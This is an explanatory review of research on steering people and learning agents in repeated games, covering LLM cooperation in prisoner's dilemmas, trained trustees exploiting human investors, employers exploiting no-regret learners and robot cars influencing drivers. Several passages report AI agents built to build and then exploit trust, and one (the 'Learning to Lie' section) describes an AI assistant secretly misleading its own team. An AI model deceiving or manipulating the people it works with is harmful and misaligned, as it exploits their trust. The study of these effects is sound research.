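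People also respond to an uncertain end. In an earlier version of the experiment with a computer that defects for good once the player defects, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) varied the chance of another round. People cooperated more in the first round when that chance was higher. Some cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps because they felt the end must be near. That is a mistake if the chance of another round is always the same, because the game is then no more likely to end after many rounds than after a few. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The players' answers were mostly accurate, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in games with a known end than in games without one.

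### Language models that know which round is last

Language models have no money at stake, but researchers can give them the same games and tell them the number of rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round cooperation games, which included the prisoner's dilemma, behavior varied widely across models.

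| Model | Early cooperation | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% in round 1 | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 2.7% in every round | Below 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour resembles the best policy for our trustee, who repays until the last round and then keeps everything. Affonso likens it to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues. But the strongest models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, faced only opponents that followed fixed rules. Against a rule such as tit for tat, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply even without any doubt about the opponent's motives.

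Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round far more often than experienced humans do. Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but accepts that it may not apply backward induction. The fall in cooperation from nearly 100% to 57% is a poor measure of the end effect because some opponents were programmed to defect. Claude cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection, so retaliation could explain much of the fall. The study ran each combination of these stronger models, games and opponents only once.

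We also can't assume that a developer's next model will behave like its last. Overall cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations of Google's Flash models.

Smaller models may not react to the last round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group gains overall. Human contributions in a comparable experiment fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions mostly stayed level or rose.

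The largest Qwen model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in games with an uncertain end than in games with a known one. But it didn't cut its contribution in the final round, even when the prompt identified it as the last, except at one randomness setting where the result did not replicate. Teo concludes that the model has learned to associate games without a fixed end with more cooperation, but doesn't work backwards from the end.

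### Backward induction or short-sightedness

A model that defects from round 1 may have reasoned back from round 10, or it may be ignoring the future altogether. Both explanations predict the same choices in a game with a known end, so we can't tell from the choices alone which is right.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found direct signs of short-sightedness in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a model that works through a problem before answering. In round 3 of a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, it used p for the probability that the opponent would cooperate, calculated an expected 3p points from cooperating and 4p + 1 from defecting, and defected. That calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how the opponent will react in the next 27.

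Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the game. In ten-round games among copies of the model, the reminder increased cooperation and delayed the first defection. A model that had defected because of backward induction would have had no reason to change, since the reminder altered neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds. The reminder made little difference to a model trained to follow instructions without extended reasoning. The researchers tested only small models, which often switched between cooperation and defection, so their cooperation did not unravel as neatly as it does among people.

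Other experiments vary what the models know about the end of the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation of 89–95% through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which the prompts gave the current round but not the total. An earlier version of the paper compared this with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. The authors later corrected the comparison because that prediction requires players to know when the game will end.

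*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes games in which one player can take a loss to give another a larger gain. When the game had a known end and no gossip about past behaviour, most models never gave, although GPT-4o Mini gave 23% of the time. When the game had public gossip and no fixed end, every model gave at least some of the time. Because both conditions changed, the uncertain end may explain only part of the difference.

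In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models that a prisoner's dilemma had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. With the payoffs they used, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is worthwhile only if the chance of ending is at most 50%, so a far-sighted player should cooperate with such a partner at 10% and 25% and defect at 75%. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions much better than OpenAI's models, which remained highly cooperative even when cooperating hurt their results. These were older, small models, and the researchers ran each tournament only once.

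### When the last contribution decides the outcome

Withholding in the last round can also be a mistake. In the game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, they all lose their savings with a known probability.

If everyone has given 2 units a round, the pool holds 108 units before the last round and each player has 22 left. If the others give 2 again, a player who also gives 2 is sure to keep 20. A player who gives nothing leaves the pool at 118 and risks losing all 22. Giving 2 has the higher expected payoff if the chance of losing everything is above 1/11, or about 9%. Unlike a repayment in the trust task, this contribution pays off in the same round.

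When Huynh and colleagues put different language models in the same group, one model that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to miss its target if the others had given exactly their fair share. Groups that had given more than they needed could absorb the shortfall. In games with scripted partners, two of the five models made the opposite mistake and kept contributing after the pool had reached its target or could no longer reach it, when another contribution could only cost them money.

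## A trained trustee against human investors

In theory, a selfish trustee in the ten-round trust task should repay investors as long as that keeps investments high, then keep everything in round 10. Dezfouli and colleagues tested whether a program could learn such a plan from data on how people invest, and whether the plan would work on new people.

People recruited on Mechanical Turk played the investor, and a trained agent played the trustee. Each participant received 40 cents plus one cent for every unit earned, so a person who never invested took home $2.40. In each round the agent returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled investment, and the investor lost units if it returned 25% or less.

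To fit the learner model, the researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that made random repayments. (The paper calls this player a "random investor", but it was the trustee.) People generally invested more after a larger repayment, so a selfish trustee had a reason to repay.

The learner model predicted which of five ranges the next investment would fall into, from 0–4 units up to 17–20. The researchers trained two agents against it, one to earn as much as possible and one to end the game with equal totals. They trained 18 versions of each agent, as in the two-square task, and this time checked them in 15,000 simulated games.

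### The agent that maximized its own earnings

The self-interested agent's reward in each round was the money it kept. When it played 209 new people, it made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply to profit from the trust it had built, and returned nothing in round 10. It learned to keep everything in the final round during training, without being programmed to do so.

The agent's repayments also depended on how much the person had just sent. When someone invested only about 4 units in an early round, the agent returned up to 75%. The likely reason is that earning trust costs the agent less when the person invests little. Four units become 12, so returning 75% costs the agent 9, while the same share of a 20-unit investment would cost it 45. A cautious investor also has more room to increase her investment. If the repayment raises her next investment from 4 to 8 units, the tripled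 sum grows by 12, which more than covers the 9. Someone who already sends 20 can't send more, so repaying her can only keep her investment from falling.

The agent earned 273 units from its human investors, according to *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which reused the data. It earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fairness agent did (p < 0.001). Dezfouli and colleagues say they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is meant for paired measurements, but the groups contained different people. They may have meant the rank-sum test, which they used in the go/no-go task. The agent did slightly better in simulation. A plot in their supplement shows it earning roughly 260 to 300 units against the learner model, depending on the training settings.

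A random trustee is easy to beat, though. It picks among the five repayments at random, so on average it gives back half of what it receives. A trustee that always returned 25% would earn 50% more from the same investments without any planning. The study did not include a fixed-rule trustee like this, just as it did not include a fixed reward schedule in the two-square task.

Even a trustee that never repaid would earn 273 units if people sent it 91 units over the ten rounds, or about 9 a round. Most people would probably stop sending that much after a few rounds without repayment, but Zhang and colleagues note that people facing the random trustee kept their investments fairly high even after low repayments. So we can't tell from the total of 273 how much the agent gained by building trust. The agent's large early repayments are better evidence of steering, because an agent with no interest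 in later rounds would not have made them.

### The agent that aimed for equal earnings

The fairness agent received no reward in the first nine rounds. After round 10, it received a penalty equal to the difference between its total and the investor's, whichever was ahead. An agent that considered only the current round would have had no reason to prefer one repayment to another until round 10, when one repayment might not be enough to close the gap.

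We can work out what equality requires in a single round. If the investor sends x units, the two players have 20 + 2x units between them, so an equal split gives each of them 10 + x. The trustee achieves this by returning a fraction

$$f = \frac{2}{3} - \frac{10}{3x}$$

of the tripled sum.

| Investment | Repayment that equalizes the round | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None, the investor is ahead even if the trustee keeps everything | – |
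| 5 | 0% | 15 |
| 8 | 25% | 18 |
| 10 | 33% | 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 30 |

Dezfouli and colleagues report that the agent returned around 30% when investments were around 10 units. The agent could not choose 30% on any single turn, so the figure must be an average, perhaps of many 25% repayments and a few larger ones.

Equalizing each round separately works badly with a cautious investor. Suppose the earlier investor, who sends 4 units when wary and 20 when trusting, becomes trusting after any repayment of a third or more. When she sends 4, she has 16 units left and the trustee has 12. Any repayment widens that gap, so an agent that wanted equality in the current round would keep everything, as a selfish trustee would, and she would stay wary for the whole game.

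| Fairness agent's policy | Investor earns | Agent earns | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each round as equal as possible | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| Return everything in round 1, half in rounds 2–9 and a quarter in round 10 | 283 | 285 | 2 |
| Keep everything in rounds 1 and 2, return 75% in round 3, half in rounds 4–9 and a quarter in round 10 | 252 | 252 | 0 |

Under the second policy, the agent gives up its first 12 units to win the investor's trust and then splits her larger investments evenly. Like the selfish trustee, it leaves its low repayment until last, taking more than half in round 10 to make up for the units it gave up early.

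The trained fairness agent behaved similarly with 155 people. In the early rounds, it made high repayments when investments were below 5 units, even though this widened the earnings gap. Later, it repaid in proportion to the investments. People invested more as the game went on, and the final earnings gap was smaller than with the random trustee or the self-interested agent (p < 0.001). Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as a win for both sides, with high earnings for both people and the agent.

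So the same kind of steering can serve the person. Both agents made early sacrifices to raise later investments, but they used the money differently. The fairness agent's goal, however, covered only the gap between the two players' totals. In the table, the third policy would score better on this goal than the second, although both players earn about 30 units less. The goal would be met equally well if the investor sent 5 units every round and got nothing back, which would leave both players with 150, even though she could have had 200 by keeping her money.

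### Language models as investors

Zhang and colleagues repeated the trust task and the two-option task with language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3) as the steered party. For the trust task, each language model played 200 games against a random trustee, and the researchers fitted a learner model to its choices. They then trained a self-interested agent and a fairness agent for each language model, and simulated 50 games with those agents. The prompt contained the results of earlier rounds and instructions to maximize earnings and reply with a single number.

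GPT-3.5 was the easiest to exploit. It kept investing heavily after low repayments, and the self-interested agent earned 377 units from it, about 100 more than from people. A trustee can't keep more than three times what the investor sends, so GPT-3.5 must have sent at least 126 of its 200 units.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 were much more cautious. With the random trustee, they rarely sent more than 10 units, even after the largest repayments. The self-interested agent had to make occasional large repayments to keep them investing, and it ended up with less than they did.

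Finishing ahead of the trustee is little evidence of GPT-4's and DeepSeek-V3's skill, because an investor that sends nothing in any round also does so, by 200 units to zero. Against the fairness agent, their caution reduced both sides' earnings, since they steadily cut their investments even when the agent made moderate repayments.

Gemini-1.5 did better by responding to how its partner behaved. In the random condition, it raised its investments more steeply after high repayments than the other models or people did. Against the self-interested agent, it earned 224 units to the agent's 205. From these totals, we can calculate that Gemini-1.5 sent about 115 units over the game and got back about 40% of the tripled sum. It therefore ended 24 units better off than if it had never invested, even though the agent was trained only to enrich itself. This is probably because repaying is worthwhile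 when a partner quickly rewards it.

Against GPT-3.5, the fairness agent evened out the totals without repaying evenly across rounds. GPT-3.5 kept its investments fairly high in the early rounds despite getting little or nothing back, so the agent repaid more later. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless*, a study of a 50-round trust game, also suggests that GPT-3.5 responds weakly to a partner's conduct. People adjusted their investments to how trustworthy a partner proved to be, while ChatGPT-3.5 favoured partners described as human.

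In the two-option task, the models played a space explorer looking for gold coins on planet X or planet Y. Both planets had the same number of rewards, but the agent successfully steered all four models toward planet X. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to settle on one planet soon after finding a coin there, so the agent could use up the rewards on the other planet almost unnoticed. GPT-3.5 was less predictable and began trying planet Y when the rewards on planet X ran out.

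GPT-3.5 was the most exploitable model in the trust task but the least settled in its choices in the other task, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's greater willingness to explore. The effect of a fixed habit may also depend on the task, since a habit of keeping money protects an investor, while a habit of choosing the target helps the agent. Susceptibility in one task may therefore be a poor guide to susceptibility in another.

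### Newer models

All four of these models are now old. Affonso's 2026 comparison of 25 models included three trust games, in which trust scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Affonso compares this range with human investors, who typically send about half their money. On this measure, some recent models are more trusting than people and others hardly invest at all.

We can't infer from these scores how a model would fare against a trustee trained on that model's habits, because the strongest models played only against partners with fixed rules. A high score could mean that a model is as exploitable as GPT-3.5, or that it invests freely until its partner stops repaying.

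The models' reactions to their partners in Affonso's cooperation games are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its partner had cooperated, but only 0.3% of the time after a defection. An agent trained against it would have a strong reason to cooperate until the last round, since one early defection would probably end the cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after a defection. An agent that learned this pattern would defect from the start, because defecting has a higher immediate payoff and also makes Llama slightly more likely to cooperate in the next round.

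These percentages combine several games and many opponents, so they are only a rough guide to what a trained agent would do. A proper test would repeat Zhang and colleagues' procedure with a new learner model and a new agent for each recent model.

### Investors who know that the trustee is an AI

Dezfouli and colleagues did not test investors who knew that a program trained to maximize its own earnings was deciding the repayments. Investors warned of this might invest less from the beginning, or invest normally and stop before round 10. They might also forget the warning after a few generous repayments. The agent would need a different policy for each of these reactions, and the learner model had no data on any of them.

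*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a trust game in which the researchers did give people this kind of warning. Participants received 100 points and could send any number of them to an AI, knowing that it was motivated to maximize its own points. But the game had only one round, so it can't show whether the warning would still affect people after the AI had treated them well for several rounds.

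People seem to start out wary of AI partners in some settings. In an experiment covered by PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants played five games and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT had made the other player's decisions. They expected it to be more selfish than a person. The label alone can have this effect. In an earlier experiment, cited in *你我谁是AI?* ("Which of us is the AI?"), everyone played with robots, and people cooperated less if they knew this than if they believed their partner was human.

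That initial wariness doesn't always appear, and people can come to favour AI trustees with experience. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six trustees, some labelled as human and some as AI. A program decided every repayment at random, with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of a return. People invested about equally in both kinds of trustee at first, but over time they invested more often in the AI ones. They were also less likely to stop investing after a loss with an AI trustee than with a "human" one. Investment in "human" trustees fell more steeply when the chance of a return was low, but that chance made no significant difference to how investment in AI trustees changed over time.

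This forgiveness matters for steering because if people withdraw less after a loss, the trustee loses less from each theft, and an agent trained on their choices would learn to cheat more often. The trustees in the study by Tan and colleagues didn't react to the investor, so nobody has seen this happen in that task. But the result suggests that a learner model fitted to people who think they are playing with humans could wrongly predict how people treat an AI.

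Conversation has a larger effect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in the laboratory, mostly against GPT-5.2. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. One exchange of messages before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference. Under the same chat rules, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another human, although this difference was marginally significant and faded in the later games.

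People also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. When they could chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% played tit for tat against a human and none did against the AI. They estimate that 40% cooperated with the AI whatever it did, compared with 15% with a human. These estimates are uncertain because cooperation rarely broke down, which made it hard to distinguish people who would always cooperate from those who would have retaliated if given cause.

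If the estimates are right, these people were exploitable. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 37. The table shows how many points an AI maximizing only its own score could earn in an average game.

| The person's strategy | AI always cooperates | AI always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 150 | 105 |
| Always cooperate | 150 | 185 |

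An AI playing against a person who uses tit for tat gains by cooperating, because the person cooperates in return. It loses that incentive if the person always cooperates. GPT-5.2 didn't exploit this. It usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always ended it. But the researchers had not trained it to maximize its points against these people, as Dezfouli and colleagues had trained their trustee. People who have had good experiences with one AI could be unprepared for another with a different goal.

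Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys the experimental evidence and concludes that how much people rely on an algorithm depends on the setting, with no general tendency to distrust algorithms or defer to them. Laboratory results may not carry over to daily life. The experiments here fit the survey's conclusion, since people's caution changed with the label, the chance to talk and the number of rounds they had played. To predict how people will treat a trained trustee, a designer would need data from people in the same situation.

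An agent can also use trust to gain influence instead of money. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), people and an AI assistant played a strategy game as a team and decided how much influence to give each member, based on how far they trusted one another's expertise. The assistant was secretly working against the team, and it used a model of how people's trust changed to decide how to mislead them. The researchers tried one model fitted to data and another based on ideas from psychology, and the assistant harmed the team with both. According to the later version of *Learning to Lie*, the fitted model predicted people's trust best, but the psychological one did nearly as well. An agent may therefore be able to steer people's trust without a large record of their past choices.

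## When the person keeps learning from the agent

The wary-or-trusting investor reacts to each repayment in the same way, however often the trustee has cheated her. Real people keep learning about the agent, which can make them easier or harder to steer. An agent can build up a good record and then exploit it, because a person who judges by past results is slow to react when conditions change. But a tactic that works at first may stop working once the person has seen it a few times.

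### A learner who goes by past results

A simple way to learn is to favour whatever has paid best so far. Suppose the game lasts T rounds, and let $\sigma_i$ be the total that option i would have earned the person up to now. She is a mean-based learner if

$$\sigma_i < \sigma_j - \delta T \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr(\text{she picks } i) \le \delta,$$

where δ shrinks towards zero as T grows. In other words, she rarely picks an option whose record is clearly worse than another's. Many standard algorithms with low standard regret, including EXP3, work this way.

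*Mean-based algorithms* (2026) describes how a seller can exploit such a learner in repeated auctions. The seller keeps prices low at first, so that high bids build up a good record, and then raises the prices.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out when this kind of timing helps the agent. They compared it with committing to one strategy for the whole game, such as playing each of two actions half the time. The Stackelberg value is the most the agent can earn per round with such a commitment if the person knows the strategy and picks her best response.

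Under mild assumptions, an agent can get close to this value against anyone with low standard regret. It plays the best fixed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is clearly best for that person. If they chose anything else in more than a small share of rounds, their regret would be high.

Against a mean-based learner with three or more options, an agent can sometimes earn much more. In an example adapted from the paper, the agent plays Top or Bottom and the person picks Left, Middle or Right. Each cell shows the agent's payoff, then the person's.

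| Agent plays | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed strategy earns the agent more than 0 a round. To earn more, the agent would have to play Bottom more than half the time while the person picked Right. But when the agent plays Bottom that often, Middle is better for her than Right, so she picks Middle and the agent gets −2.

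Suppose the agent instead plays Top for 50 rounds and Bottom for 50. The table shows what each option would have earned her in total.

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Her next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | −50 | 0 | Left |
| 51 | −0.5 | −49 | 0 | Right |
| 75 | −24.5 | −25 | 0 | Right |
| 99 | −48.5 | −1 | 0 | Right |

She picks Right for the last 49 rounds, and the agent earns 98. Middle would have given her 1 in each of those rounds, but she avoids it because of its bad record in the first half. Her standard regret is only 0.5, since no single option would have earned her more than 0 over the whole game.

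Her totals are the state in this sequential decision problem. The agent gave up nothing in the first half, but it used those rounds to move her totals to a point where Right would stay in the lead. Deng and colleagues show that only the differences between the totals matter, so two numbers are enough to describe the state of a person with three options. They left open how to compute the best plan in general.

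An agent may also need a very long game. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) proves that against some mean-based learners, even getting close to the Stackelberg value takes exponentially many rounds. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) finds that a similarly long time is needed when the agent doesn't know the person's payoffs and tries to infer them by testing strategies and observing her responses. She responds to the whole history, so the agent has to play each new strategy long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds. If each test takes as long as all the earlier ones together, the total time doubles with every test.

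### An employer who stops paying

The best plan is known and simple for one common kind of contract. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the worker tries. The employer is the steering agent, and the worker is a mean-based learner. In the paper's main example, with amounts scaled so that a success is worth $60 to the employer, the worker has three choices.

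| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% |
| Half | $10 | 50% |
| Full | $30 | 100% |

If the pay never changes, the employer must offer at least $20 per success to get half effort, or $40 to get full effort. Either way, it keeps $20 a round on average, or $2,400 over 120 rounds.

Now suppose the employer pays just over $40 per success for 60 rounds and then nothing. The worker compares what each level of effort would have earned her so far.

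| After round | No effort | Half effort | Full effort | Her next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $0 | about $600 | just above half effort | Full |
| 61 | $0 | $590 | $570 | Half |
| 90 | $0 | $300 | −$300 | Half |
| 120 | $0 | $0 | −$1,200 | – |

Full effort soon looks bad, but half effort still has a better record than doing nothing, so she keeps working without pay. The employer earns $1,200 in the first half and about $1,800 in the second. The total of $3,000 is 25% more than any fixed contract would bring.

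The worker loses her first-half gains in the second half and ends up with roughly nothing. If she had stopped working when the pay stopped, she would have kept $600. A fixed $40 contract would have earned her $1,200, although a fixed $20 contract would also have left her with nothing.

Our investor reacts only to the last repayment and loses money to the trustee in just one round. The worker gives every past round equal weight, so the employer can exploit her for 60 rounds.

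Guruganesh and colleagues prove that a plan of this form is optimal whenever the employer pays a fixed share of the value produced. Paying early is better because the worker's choices depend on her average pay so far, and a dollar paid in round 1 raises that average for the whole game, while a dollar paid near the end affects only the few rounds left. With more complicated contracts, which pay different amounts for several possible outcomes, stopping all pay at once may not be best. In one case the researchers found by computer search, the best plan of this form earns at most 0.753 a round, while another plan earns at least 0.764.

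The worker can also gain from being steered. In some jobs, many levels of effort bring the employer about the same profit under fixed pay, but the higher levels produce far more total value, so an employer with a fixed contract may settle for low effort. An employer who plans to stop paying later has a reason to start with high pay and high effort, and the worker may keep part of the extra value. In one family of examples with n levels of effort, the employer's earnings relative to the best fixed contract grow in proportion to n, and the worker's grow in proportion to log n.

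### When the employer does not know the horizon

The employer in the example has to know roughly when the work will end. If it ends after round 60, the plan has earned no more than fixed pay. If it continues past round 120, half effort has a worse record than doing nothing, so the worker stops trying and the employer earns nothing more. By round 150, the employer's average has fallen back to $20 a round, and if the work went on longer, fixed pay would have been better. Paying the worker again could restore her effort, but the employer would first have to make up for the bad record.

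Guruganesh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Consider an employer who knows only that the work will last between T and kT rounds, and who wants to beat fixed pay by some percentage wherever in that range the work ends. For any percentage, however small, this is impossible if k is large enough, even if the employer varies the pay at random. For any given k, the employer can still gain some advantage if one was possible with a known horizon, but it may be tiny. The employer stays ahead only by using up the worker's good experience, which eventually runs out.

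Uncertainty about when the game will end deters our trustee from cheating, because the investor may still react. But it hurts the employer, because the worker may stop making an effort before the game is over.

### Which learning rules resist

A person can protect herself by keeping a stricter record. In the game with Top and Bottom, she picked Right in 49 rounds, all after the agent had switched to Bottom. If she had looked at only those rounds, she would have seen that Middle was better by 1 each time.

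Swap regret measures this kind of mistake. It takes all the rounds in which she chose a given option, finds the best replacement for that option in those rounds, and adds up the shortfalls over all her options. If $b_t$ is her choice in round t and $u_t(b)$ is what option b would have paid her, then

$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u_t(\pi(b_t)) - u_t(b_t) \,\big],$$

where π can replace each option with any other. Her standard regret in the example was 0.5, but her swap regret is 49.5.

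Deng and colleagues prove that an agent can't earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value per round against a person with low swap regret. We can see why by grouping the rounds by her choice. In the rounds where she chose Right, Right must be nearly a best response to the agent's average play in those rounds. The agent could therefore have earned about as much from them by committing to that average. The same holds for each of her other options, so changing strategy over time gives the agent no noticeable advantage.

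Low standard regret is enough protection in two special cases. If she has only two options, it implies low swap regret. If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, the agent can profit only at her expense, and low standard regret limits how much she can lose.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that in a similar game, a learner with low swap regret resists because she tracks payoffs separately for each action she took. If the unpaid worker did the same, she would notice that half effort had cost her $10 in every round since she switched to it.

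*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an agent can earn far more than the Stackelberg value. But even low swap regret may not protect learners when an agent faces more than one of them. In a game in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners each try to match the agent's choice, while the agent wants them to choose differently from each other. The agent can exploit them jointly even if both have low swap regret.

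The safer rule can also cost the learner money. In the jobs where both sides gain from changing pay, a worker with low swap regret would get only the best fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that she would then earn less than a worker who learns more naively.

A far-sighted person may instead try to steer the agent. In Wu, Zhong and Yang's *Learning to Lead* (2025), a person reports private information to the agent in each round, and may lie now to get better terms later. The agent makes lying less attractive by responding to reports only after a delay. If she values each round at 90% of the one before, a benefit delayed by 50 rounds is worth about 0.5% of its original value to her. She then has little reason to think beyond the current round, and the agent can learn from what she reports.

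### How people adapt to robots

These results are theorems about learning rules. A real worker would probably notice much sooner that the pay had stopped, and experiments with robots suggest that people can adapt within a dozen encounters.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a common method for self-driving cars. The car assumes that a human driver will respond to its plan in whatever way earns her the most points, and it chooses the plan that works best given that response. It treats every encounter as new, so it expects her to react the same way each time. In the experiment, the car tried to slow the driver down without a collision, for example by merging in front of her.

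The researchers ran the test with 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator. Each person met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout, and earned points for moving forward, staying on the road and avoiding crashes. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. They became more likely to pass on the highway and at the intersection between the first encounter and the last. Their choices did not change significantly at the roundabout, where few people had yielded at the start.

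The drivers in the simulator also got further by the last encounter in all three settings. They had practised without the robot car until they scored like experts, so better general driving skill is unlikely to explain much of the change. They had learned how the robot car behaved and could avoid it.

### Tracking a person who changes

To keep its influence, Sagheb and colleagues' robot models the person at two levels. The variable z describes her current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ describes how she changes strategy in response to the robot. For example, φ might contain the rule "slow down when the car merges". If s is the positions of both cars, a the robot's action and h hers, the model is

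$$z' = g_s(s,a,h,z,\phi), \qquad \phi' = g_l(s,a,h,\phi).$$

The first equation describes how she reacts now, and the second describes how her way of reacting changes. Earlier methods leave out the second equation. If the car keeps merging in front of her, φ may change from "slow down" to "speed up and block it", and a robot that treats φ as fixed won't predict this change.

The robot can see the cars but not z or φ, so it keeps a belief about z and φ, like a trustee who can't see the investor's trust. Unlike the trustee, the robot must also infer how the person's reactions are changing. Finding the exact best policy takes too much computation except in small problems, so the researchers used approximations.

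One approximation, tested on a drone, gives the robot an extra reward for leaving the person uncertain about its goals. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding only when someone came very close and yielding from further away. Eleven people walked back and forth across its path to fetch blocks, 25 times with this drone and 25 times with one that used a fixed model. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from people.

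The drone study is weaker evidence that influence fades with a fixed model. The fixed-model drone backed away more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The unpredictable drone sometimes let people come closer before it yielded, which would reduce the time it spent backing away even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

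The researchers tested a fuller version of the method in the driving simulator. Twenty people each drove 180 trials, with 30 on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each of three robot cars. One car used a fixed model, another added random noise to the fixed-model car's actions, and the third tracked how the driver was changing. All three slowed drivers down at first, but only the tracking car kept doing so. Over all the trials, drivers made significantly less progress with it than with either of the other cars. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

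Drivers found the tracking car the hardest of the three to predict, even compared with the noisy one. Noise in the steering and speed may be easy to ignore if the car's overall plan stays the same. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the tracking car's success came from predicting how drivers would change and how much came from being hard to predict.

When the car succeeded in these studies, the driver often did worse, because she earned points for the progress the car was trying to prevent. The researchers describe the goal as safer, more defensive driving, but the car's reward depended only on her speed and collisions, so it would try to slow her down even on a road where she was already driving safely.

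### Influence and trust in BAIT

Being unpredictable can make people trust a robot less. For *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), including Sagheb and three of Sagheb's co-authors, built a controller that weighs influence against trust. Their robot car has to merge into a human driver's lane. If the driver expects the car to give way, she has less reason to let it in.

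In this model, φ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly she expects the car to yield. The controller estimates φ from her driving and from how close the cars come, then plans a few steps ahead. It gives each possible future a cost of

$$\beta\, C_{\text{influence}} + (1-\beta)\, C_{\text{trust}},$$

where β sets the balance between the two aims. Write H for her uncertainty about whether the car will yield, which is 0 when she is sure either way and 1 when both seem equally likely. With the weights used in the experiments, the costs are

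$$C_{\text{influence}} = 0.8(1-H)^2 + 0.2\phi^2, \qquad C_{\text{trust}} = 0.9H^2 + 0.1(1-\phi)^2.$$

| What the driver expects | φ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car won't yield | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Either is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will yield | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

When β is 1, the car tries to keep her unsure of what it will do. When β is 0, it tries to be predictable, preferably by letting her expect it to yield. In both cases, the controller rejects plans with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge.

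A third version of the controller chooses between these two settings at each merge. It keeps her uncertain about what it will do if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if its estimate of φ is above 0.7, and otherwise tries to be predictable.

In simulations, Mun and colleagues also tried a car that was predictable but assertive. Simulated drivers got as far against it as against the predictable car that yielded, while the car that kept them uncertain held them back much more. The researchers conclude that predictability matters more than whether the driver expects the car to yield. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive after a period of certainty, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

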